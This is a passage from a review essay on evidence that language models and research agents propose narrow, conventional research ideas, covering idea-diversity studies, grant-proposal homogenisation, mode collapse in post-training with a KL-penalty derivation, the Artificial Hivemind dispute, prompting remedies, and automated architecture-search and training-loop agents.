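The wording of the ideas supports the same conclusion. For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chen and colleagues reduced every idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of model ideas and 2.35% of human ones, and "replace" in 0.92% of model ideas and 9.13% of human ones. People also used "decouple" about eleven times as often as the models did.

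This pattern may partly reflect paradigm conservatism, because replacing something means giving up part of what the field uses, while integrating two things lets a researcher keep both. But most of the human replacements were probably ordinary changes to one component of a system, which is normal science. An integration can also be radical, as when Haithem Taha's group combined aerodynamics with a principle from nineteenth-century mechanics. The categories classify ideas by form, and an idea of any form can leave a field's assumptions unchanged.

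These habits are also hard to spot in a single idea. The automatic annotator rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but the model's ideas as a set were much more concentrated. A researcher who asks it for one suggestion may get an excellent one and have no reason to suspect that most of the others would also be bridges.

On a subset of 1,000 papers, Chen and colleagues had two models read the full text of the earlier papers and write their own summaries before proposing anything. The models' ideas moved slightly further from the human distribution on both motivations and methods. Longer reasoning had a bigger effect. When Qwen3-8B used its "thinking" mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, its share of bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1% and its share of syntheses from 38.7% to 52.2%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bridges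 rose from 52.2% to 59.1% and syntheses from 22.5% to 30.7%. The tests covered only two models, one of them very small, but they are evidence against the idea that models propose bridges only because they haven't read or thought enough.

The task probably accounts for some of the difference, because connecting the papers is a natural response to being given six abstracts and asked to find a gap across them. The scientists were never given that task. A model worked out their "starting papers" afterwards from the finished article. Chen and colleagues found that the preference for bridging persisted under other prompts, but the model was still given a set of papers each time. It seems less likely that the task accounts for a fourfold or fivefold difference, and it doesn't explain why longer reasoning makes the models bridge more.

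Another difficulty is that the comparison sets one model against thousands of research teams. A single laboratory also favours certain approaches, and its next hundred ideas might not score 0.92 either. The comparison is therefore an unfair test of whether a model has a narrower range of ideas than one scientist, but it is the right one if thousands of scientists are going to ask the same model for ideas. Using different models may not add much variety, since Chen and colleagues found that ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the same papers resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

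A model also assigned the categories. Two of the three researchers checked its labels and mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect). However, they checked the labels on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Evidence from working scientists is still scarce, as Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

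Models also produce narrower sets of ideas when no scientific field is involved. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets of business ideas and other creative tasks, including one in which Dutch students and GPT-3 thought up unusual uses for things. In all five, the models' ideas were more alike than people's, by between 0.38 standard deviations (a small difference) and 5.5 (a very large one). The models tested, GPT-3 and GPT-4, are old. Thinking up unusual uses for things doesn't depend on a scientific paradigm, so part of the narrowness in models' research ideas may come from how developers train them and have little to do with the scientific literature.

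### Proposals against the papers of 2026

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest models in these studies, but newer ones may do better. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two from July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also fixed the problem of handing models a bundle of papers by letting its agents search a library of tens of thousands, published up to the end of 2025, and choose what to read. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers that people published between January and August 2026 in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research.

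They compared references and ideas separately. For references, they divided the number of papers that two documents both cite by the number that at least one cites, and found the closest counterpart for each document. For ideas, a model judged whether two documents agreed on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan, with rarer agreements counting for more. Because human papers also differ from one another, they scored each one against the others and used the result as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas. They agreed with human papers on problems and motivations much more often than on approaches and plans.

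The low scores show that the models' ideas differ from scientists' ideas, not that the models are conservative. The benchmark rewards a model for proposing what the community went on to do, so a conventional model would do well, while a revolutionary idea that nobody else pursued would get no credit. A proposal that nobody published could be an opportunity that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues had experts compare proposals with 2026 papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. They conclude that these were mostly weak ideas. However, experts in a field are also the people most likely to underrate an idea that departs from it.

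Their measure of variety is more relevant. They compared each proposal with its nearest neighbours in the same set and calculated the percentage of it that none of them shared. Human papers scored between 84% and 88% in the four areas. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, told only that it was a researcher in the area, scored between 13% and 19%. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released more than a year earlier, scored between 35% and 43% under the same conditions. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it gives no sign that the narrowness is going away by itself.

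Giving each agent a topic made a large difference. When agents had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's scores rose to between 52% and 63%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% in machine-learning systems, where human papers scored 85%, and it drew on a wider range of references than the human papers did in all four areas. But its proposals didn't become much more like human research, and in most areas they matched fewer human ideas than Llama 4 Scout's did. So variety is fairly easy to increase, at least within a list of topics that somebody has already drawn up from the literature, but it is harder to get variety that is worth having.

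All of these comparisons use published papers as the human side, which authors and reviewers had already filtered. The models' ideas were unfiltered, except that some of the agent programs revise and rank theirs. Reviewers may reject many proposals to combine two popular techniques, in which case scientists' unfiltered ideas would resemble the models' ideas more than published ones do. A fairer test would compare the models' ideas with rejected submissions or scientists' first drafts.

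The models also got only one attempt, or a few rounds of revision without any experiments. Chen and colleagues point out that real researchers draw on failed attempts, collaborators and years of pursuing the same questions. None of these comparisons can show whether agents get more varied ideas by running experiments. It is also unclear how much models influenced the human papers from 2026, since many scientists now write with a model's help.

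### When scientists write with models

Scientists' own use of models could narrow research even if they keep choosing the questions. The best evidence comes from American grant proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) draws on every proposal, funded or rejected, that researchers at two large universities submitted for 2021 to 2025 to the National Science Foundation (about 1,600) and the National Institutes of Health (about 4,100). It also uses the summaries of about 131,000 projects that the two agencies funded across the country.

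Qian and colleagues first had to estimate what fraction of the sentences in each summary a model had altered. They took summaries from 2021, before most people had access to language models, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. The originals and the rewrites used words at different rates, which let them estimate the fraction in new summaries. It rose sharply from 2023. Summaries then fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a model and another with roughly 10% to 15% of sentences altered.

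The study measured a proposal's distinctiveness as its average embedding distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked each year's proposals from least to most distinctive. It compared each scientist only with themselves, so the results don't depend on whether unadventurous scientists use models more. When a scientist moved from light use of a model (the 25th percentile) to heavy use (the 75th), the distinctiveness of their NSF projects fell by about 5 places out of 100, and that of their NIH projects by about 4. Proposals at the two universities also tended to be less distinctive with heavier use.

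Models tend to smooth out people's prose, so the text might have become more alike while the ideas stayed the same. Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive the 2021 summaries were before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them and found almost no difference, so smoother prose is unlikely to explain the increase in similarity.

At the NIH, heavy use of a model was also associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers from the project, though the extra papers were not among the most highly cited. Neither advantage appeared at the NSF. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that will reliably produce several papers, and that models help scientists write proposals that fit this pattern, though he stresses that this is speculation. If he is right,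 some of the conservatism comes from the reviewers.

Qian and colleagues say that they found correlations, though journalists were quick to read them as cause and effect, as in Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). If scientists wrote their adventurous proposals by hand and let a model draft the routine ones that their laboratories need to pay staff, the same pattern would appear without the model influencing any ideas. Comparing proposals by the same scientist doesn't rule this out. Qian and colleagues found that heavy use of a model didn't move scientists further from their own earlier proposals, so they seem to have stayed in their usual line of research while moving towards what the agency likes to fund. A drop of 4 or 5 places is also modest.

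Others have looked for an effect on the whole literature and mostly failed to find one. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Certain words, such as "underscore", had surged since 2022, and "delve" had risen and then fallen. To measure the variety of topics, they counted how often each paper used each word or scientific term. They then compared random pairs of papers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms at the same rates and 1 if they have no terms in common.

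In physics and mathematics, the average distance between papers hardly changed. In computer science it fell steadily over the decade as papers became more alike, but the fall began long before 2022 and if anything slowed slightly afterwards. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to the discipline's concentration on deep learning and generative AI. In the health and life sciences, most of an apparent sharp drop in variety after 2022 disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data availability and authors' contributions, which journals had increasingly standardised.

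These results can be true alongside those of Qian and colleagues, because ideas could converge a good deal within each subfield while the average distance between random pairs of papers barely changed. Suppose a discipline consists of 100 equally large subfields, so that two papers picked at random come from the same subfield only 1% of the time. If the papers inside every subfield moved 10% closer together, from a distance of 0.80 to 0.72, the average for the discipline would fall by just 0.0008. The grant study tests for a subtler change and compares proposals with what the same agency has recently funded.

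The history of computer science also complicates comparisons between models and people. For years, scientists made the field more uniform on their own by crowding into a few promising areas, and some of the human papers that make models look narrow by comparison come from this period. The literature up to 2025 can't show much about the effect of models that choose research questions, because until then scientists used models mainly for help with writing, coding and searching the literature.

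## Mode collapse in training, and how it differs from conservatism

Models also give a narrow range of answers when no scientific paradigm is involved, as GPT-3 did when it listed unusual uses for things. At least part of that narrowness is mode collapse, which happens after pretraining, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed model has lost most of its peaks, so it keeps giving the same few answers.

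Mode collapse and paradigm conservatism can occur separately. Suppose a model answers every request for a way to improve language models with the same proposal, to replace gradient descent with evolution strategies. Its answers have collapsed completely, with an embedding distance of about zero between any two, but the proposal is unorthodox. Another model might propose a thousand optimizers, each with its own formula. It would score well on most measures of variety, yet all of its proposals assume that networks should learn by following gradients.

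Asking either model for more variety could backfire. The first model would become more conventional, because most of the answers it has stopped giving are ordinary, and the second would probably just produce more optimizers. You can detect collapse by comparing a model's answers with one another, but to detect conservatism you have to compare them with the field's assumptions, which somebody must first write down.

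Conservatism and mode collapse can also add up. If a model copies a field's 2% share of dissenting proposals, a hundred tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one. If post-training then cuts the model's share to 0.02%, the chance falls to about 2%.

### Where variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They compared 13 versions, all with about 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the average embedding distance between the 16 answers was 0.32 for the base model.

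The developers had trained the base model in three ways. The Think and Instruct versions both went through imitation of examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
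|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining, so the model learns to give answers in roughly the proportions they occur in the examples. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple path-finding task in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. In that task, the best-fitting model chooses each next step exactly as often as the examples do. If the examples all resemble one another, the model's answers will too. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and here it removed most of the variety at once.

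Instruct started from the copy of Think that had already been through this stage, then imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Imitation can therefore widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data matters more than the training method, but the comparison isn't clean, because the two versions also differ in their starting points and in whether they write out their reasoning. To test the effect of written reasoning, they made Think answer directly. Its accuracy fell, by 32% on the hardest mathematics, but its answers were as similar to one another as before.

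The next stage was preference tuning with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. Instruct lost a further 23 points at this stage. Think lost only 4, probably because it had little variety left, and it gained slightly on three mathematics and code tasks.

The reinforcement learning mostly used problems whose answers a program could check. It hardly changed the averages, though on a set of school mathematics problems Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage alone. RL-Zero's 93% is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. But the RL-Zero versions improved less in areas where they received no reward. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time.

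Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because a base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. On the school mathematics problems, a single answer from the base model was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% for Think. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On a set of simple programming problems, 38% remained.

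The loss of diversity is also easy to miss when reading. Think's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A list of research proposals could likewise use varied wording but contain few different ideas. However, none of the 15 tasks involved research, and the models were small.

### What a KL penalty preserves

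Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the new model close to the old one. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the old model gives to an answer *y*, π(*y*) the new model's probability, and *R*(*y*) the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Training then maximises

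Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The probabilities must also add up to one. To enforce this, subtract λ(Σ π(*y*) − 1) from the expression, where λ is a number still to be found, and set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

*R*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) = *R*(*y*)/β − 1 − λ/β. The last two terms are the same for every answer, so

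π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). For any two answers, dividing one such expression by the other gives

π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂) = (π₀(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₂)) × exp((*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂))/β).

If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio doesn't change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this well-known result as its benchmark for ideal reinforcement learning.

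Suppose that a model proposes a good conventional idea 45% of the time, an equally good unorthodox one 1% of the time, and something worthless the other 54%. Good ideas earn a reward of 1, worthless ones earn 0, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the weight of both good ideas by exp(4), or about 55. After rescaling, the probability is about 95.8% for the conventional idea and about 2.1% each for the unorthodox and worthless ones. The unorthodox idea is about twice as common as before, but the conventional idea is still 45 times as common as the unorthodox one.

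Researchers who call the penalty a safeguard compare it with training without one. Wang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without the penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but its correct paths then became less varied until it gave only one for each pair of start and destination. With the penalty, it kept several paths but was less accurate. Wang and colleagues call the effect double-edged because the penalty keeps a valid but improbable step from disappearing but also from becoming common.

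Others see the penalty as a cause of collapse. Karouzos and colleagues cite GX-Chen and others, who argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a single-peaked target distribution by construction. The formula allows this in two ways. If the old model strongly favors one answer, the new model will still favor it over equally good ones. And when β is small, the exponential magnifies trivial differences in reward. If two answers were equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a β of 0.02 makes the first 148 times as likely as the second.

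So both sides can be right, depending on the old model and on β. The penalty preserves the old model's variety but can't create a balance that the old model lacks. This is a drawback for research ideas, because a model that stays close to the old one also keeps its conservatism.

### When two answers are equally good

Without any penalty, training maximises only the expected reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the expected reward is the same however the model divides its probability between them, so the objective favours neither. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training can still favour one of them. The model learns only from answers it has given, so a common answer receives more updates than a rare one.

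They analysed a model that picks one answer from a list. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of two answers, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be their advantages, meaning how far each answer's reward exceeds the model's current average. During training, log(*p*₁/*p*₂) changes at the rate *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂. Suppose two good answers, each with a reward of 1, have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and a worthless answer with a reward of 0 has the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so the first answer becomes more likely relative to the second even though they are equally good.

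Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially, but their equation gives a weaker result when the rewards are equal. As the worthless answer disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero, so the gap widens more and more slowly. If all the model's answers were equally good from the start, the expected change would be zero.

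Real training also involves chance. In the setting that Wang and colleagues studied, every correct answer the model gives becomes a little more likely, so an answer that comes up a few extra times by luck is more likely to come up again. They proved that, on average, this moves a fully accurate model further from an even split among the correct steps or leaves it equally far.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues built a small grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt with a group of others at the same problem. The model reached both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. A conventional research idea may have a similar advantage if it can be reached from many starting points.

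Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often that outcome occurs in the group. Rare successes then receive larger rewards, and probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards. If the reward rated the conventional and unorthodox research ideas in the example equally, each would end up at 50%, so the method could reduce conservatism as well as collapse. On a benchmark where a model has to find all the hypotheses that fit some data, the method raised the share of valid hypotheses recovered from 16% to 44% for causal graphs and from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures.

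That benchmark was small enough for its makers to list every valid hypothesis, and a program could tell when two answers were the same. Neither is possible for research proposals in general. Training would require deciding whether two proposals with different titles count as one idea, and a model might have to do this thousands of times.

Some newer training methods narrow a model's range of answers more than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, using one of its correct answers to guide the others. A common answer is the most likely to be used as the example, and the teacher then favours answers that resemble it. Even at the method's mathematical optimum, an answer that was already more common can become more common still relative to an equally correct one. In their experiments with a model of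 1.7 billion weights, self-distillation did well on the first attempt at a problem, but further attempts solved few new problems. It failed altogether on a test that required less familiar approaches.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim of mode collapse concerns everyday requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users and sent each one 50 times to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They measured the similarity between responses as the cosine between their embeddings, which is at most 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about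 success.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may overlap because the companies share data or train on text that other models produced. They couldn't check this because the companies keep their training details private.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that *Artificial Hivemind* had no proper null, a reference showing how similar responses would be without collapse. Its only reference compared responses to different requests, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself warns that this reference isn't a matched baseline.

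Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and another to a thief who steals hours. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label each response's main idea. The pairs found by grouping embeddings had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded the 0.8 threshold. For the pairs found by labelling, the median was 0.70 and 20% exceeded the threshold. Two responses can therefore count as "converged" even though they contain different ideas.

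Some of the effect survived. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, about two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues think the published evidence fails to establish a hivemind and that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, but they don't claim that the models are diverse.

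They also re-examined the study's most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had seen two main groups of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers. In the reanalysis, 90.2% of the original responses mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving, and there were many rarer images. In a new set of responses from 15 recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Responses about time were also among the least varied across 12 topics.

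Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might well choose it as often as models do. If they did, the models would be conservative without having collapsed. If people chose it only 30% of the time, training would have exaggerated a human habit. Neither group of researchers has the human responses needed to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few from online workers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The comparisons of research ideas with published papers do at least include human work.

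### What prompting brings back

Jiang and colleagues tried to recover variety with min-p sampling, which discards improbable words using a cutoff that depends on the model's confidence, but responses stayed very similar. They concluded that developers should also change training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the data min-p's inventors collected show no gain in variety, so its failure proves little about other remedies.

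They tested rewording the request instead. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and do something different. All five rewordings raised variety on most of the embedding measures. With the strongest ones, the share of classifiable responses using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

The wording became much more varied, but there is little evidence that many more ideas appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effective number of ideas, which is 3 when the responses are as varied as three equally common ideas would be. It rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The share of responses that fitted no clear category also rose, from 20% to about 40%.

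Planning can make the ideas more varied. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected pools of 150 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the model to make each response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task raised the average embedding distance by 0.04 to 0.06. It also raised automatic quality scores and used about 10% more text. A stronger method first asked the model for five broad directions, then generated 30 responses in each. Combining the two methods gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. The tasks were very short stories, slogans and new uses for objects such as a shoe, so the result may not carry over to research.

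This approach is limited because the model chooses the directions itself. A model that assumes gradient descent is the only way to train a network could list five directions and fill each with a different family of gradient-based optimizers. To produce anything else, it would have to name a direction outside its usual assumptions, and the instruction doesn't identify those assumptions.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, applied a related method to choosing research directions. They built profiles of 95 AI researchers from their biographies and up to 15 recent papers each, and had a model generate several directions for each person. Their program then picked one direction per researcher, favouring those that suited the person and penalising those that resembled directions already chosen for others. The average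 similarity between a direction and the one most like it was 0.608, down from 0.704 when a model made one suggestion from a basic profile.

The ideas spread out because the researchers differ. The score favours work that a researcher can already carry out and defend to reviewers, with some room to learn, and penalises directions that are too distant. A proposal to abandon the field's main method would probably score badly on all these criteria. Colleagues would no longer all receive the same suggestion, which is useful, but each would receive one close to their existing work.

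A more promising approach prompts the model to move away from its usual answers. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) borrows techniques that designers use against fixation, the tendency to stay with familiar solutions. In one of its prompts, the model lists ideas, sorts them into categories and then produces ideas outside those categories. Across 81 design problems and five models, simple prompting strategies made the solutions more original, measured as distance from what the models produced with ordinary prompts, but different models still gave similar answers. If a model's usual answers rest on an unstated assumption, ideas outside every category on its list could still rest on the same assumption.

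## Which methods research agents reach for when they run experiments

The ideas that Tang and Yang collected mostly used methods absent from the papers the models had read, but nobody had to make those methods work. Running an experiment takes code, computing time and usually several fixes, so an agent that runs experiments has reasons to choose its methods cautiously that don't apply to one that only writes proposals. Its logs also show which methods it tried first and which it gave up on.

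### Default libraries and languages

Most small choices in an experiment, such as which software library to import, go unspecified. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 small programming tasks that did not name a library. NumPy, the standard Python library for arithmetic on arrays, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other library.

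Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues take as a sign of low diversity. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the models' range was about as wide as the tasks called for. The prompt also required an external library, though the models' library preferences were similar when the wording changed.

In a better test, Twist and colleagues asked models to write the first code for projects where Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. The models still chose Python in 58% of cases, and none used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When the researchers asked the same models to list the best tools for each project, the lists were a poor guide to what the models then used. So a model can know of an alternative and still write its code the usual way.

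The models tested were old (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), and none was doing research. For a deep-learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the PyTorch library every time, while GPT-4o-mini used its rival TensorFlow 97% of the time, so their defaults didn't simply copy what is popular.

### Searches for new designs

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for better network designs. In an ordinary transformer, attention relates each word to every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a published linear-attention design. In each round, one model proposed a change and wrote the code, the system trained a small network with it, and another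 model analysed the result. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU hours, Liu and colleagues claimed 106 state-of-the-art designs, revised to 105 in a later version of the paper.

The agent was told to make "significant architectural modifications, not just tweaks", but it could rewrite only one kind of layer, and it had to keep the layer's inputs, outputs, width and number of attention heads. Every small network trained on the same text for 2,000 steps with AdamW, a very common optimizer. The program also discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a design probably had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This precaution was sensible, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

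A third of each design's score came from an LLM judge. On the judge's ten-point scale, DeltaNet was a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a published improvement on it, was a 10, so even a much bolder design couldn't score higher with the judge than Gated DeltaNet.

Liu and colleagues traced 51.7% of the design ideas to the literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original. These designs relied heavily on gates (components that control how much of a signal passes through) and convolutions (which combine neighbouring words), and rarely used exotic parts such as mechanisms inspired by physics. HybridGateFlow, for example, recombines well-known parts by adding a short convolution, a long convolution and an unchanged copy of the signal to DeltaNet's output and learning how to weight them. Liu and colleagues think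 relying on the knowledge base is desirable in such a specialised field.

The new designs made modest gains over Gated DeltaNet. In networks of 340 million weights, they averaged between 42.4% and 44.6% on seven tests, compared with 42.1% for Gated DeltaNet. Some of the smallest gains may be luck, since the search kept the winners of a very large number of attempts. The five designs that Liu and colleagues timed at a larger size also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 42% more memory. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same counts of rounds and designs, describes the 105 more modestly as designs that beat DeltaNet.

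Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave their system, DeepScientist, more freedom over methods. People chose three tasks: finding which agent caused a team of agents to fail, making language models generate text faster, and detecting text that a model wrote. For each task, they also chose a recent published method, reproduced it by hand and gave the system the code. DeepScientist then looked for weaknesses in each method and proposed ways around them.

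An LLM judge scored every idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness (*v*ᵤ), quality (*v*_q) and exploration value (*v*ₑ). The system tested the idea with the highest *w*ᵤ*v*ᵤ + *w*_q*v*_q + κ*v*ₑ. Larger weights *w*ᵤ and *w*_q favor ideas that look good, and a larger κ favors ideas whose outcome is uncertain.

| Task | Ideas | Tested | Beat the starting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting model-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
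| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
| Faster text generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |

More than three-quarters of the ideas were never run, so the judge's selection mattered a great deal. That selection seems to have helped, because testing 100 random ideas per task produced almost no successes. Experts who examined 300 failures found that about 60% came from errors in the code. Ideas that depart further from the existing program are presumably harder to code correctly, so coding errors probably affected the more radical ideas most.

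Weng and colleagues say that DeepScientist redesigned core methods rather than simply combining existing techniques. Its text detectors partly support this. The first switched to a statistical distribution that handles extreme values better, and the next two treated text as a signal and analysed it with wavelets and phase, which come from signal processing. These methods already existed but were new to this task. The benchmark, the measure of success and the detectors' underlying language model stayed the same. Three human reviewers gave the system's five papers an average rating of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for ICLR 2025 submissions.

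### Training loops and speed runs

By 2026, several groups were using agents to improve training programs in a loop, with a program scoring every attempt. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 trials on three such tasks. No human chose or repaired a trial during the search.

| Task | Measure | Start | End | Main changes |
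|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | Adjusting the network during testing; small changes to attention; compression settings |
| NanoChat-D12 | Score on language tests | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | Faster attention code; more training text in the time saved |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds to reach 96% accuracy on images | 26.36 | 25.15 | Skipping checks used only for logging; shorter training; faster warm-up |

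The largest gain, 38.7% on NanoChat, illustrates how these loops work. An agent noticed that most of the network's layers were using a slow version of attention and moved them to a faster one. A later agent read this in the shared log and used the time saved to train on more text, which produced more than half of the total gain. This is good engineering and goes beyond tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the step size), but it uses only known techniques. Ning and colleagues conclude that their agents combined, transferred and repaired known methods and invented nothing comparable to the transformer. They also cite MLGym, a set of research tasks for agents, where gains often came from hyperparameters rather than new hypotheses or algorithms.

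Other research loops use much the same methods. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents ran 75 experiments on a small language model with a 300-second training limit. Seven changes helped, together cutting the error measure by about 2%. These changes gave the network more training steps, more capacity or a better optimizer.

The nanoGPT speed run is a contest to train a small GPT to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), the software around the model had little effect on the final records but did change how models worked. With one such program, they often tested an optimizer on artificial gradients or tuned its coefficients before starting a real run, which is careful normal science on a standard question.

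Stronger models won't necessarily get more freedom to choose their methods. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Human researchers still specified linear attention, a published baseline and a limit of 80 rounds, and designs that needed more compute were trained on less text.

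### When nobody supplies the score

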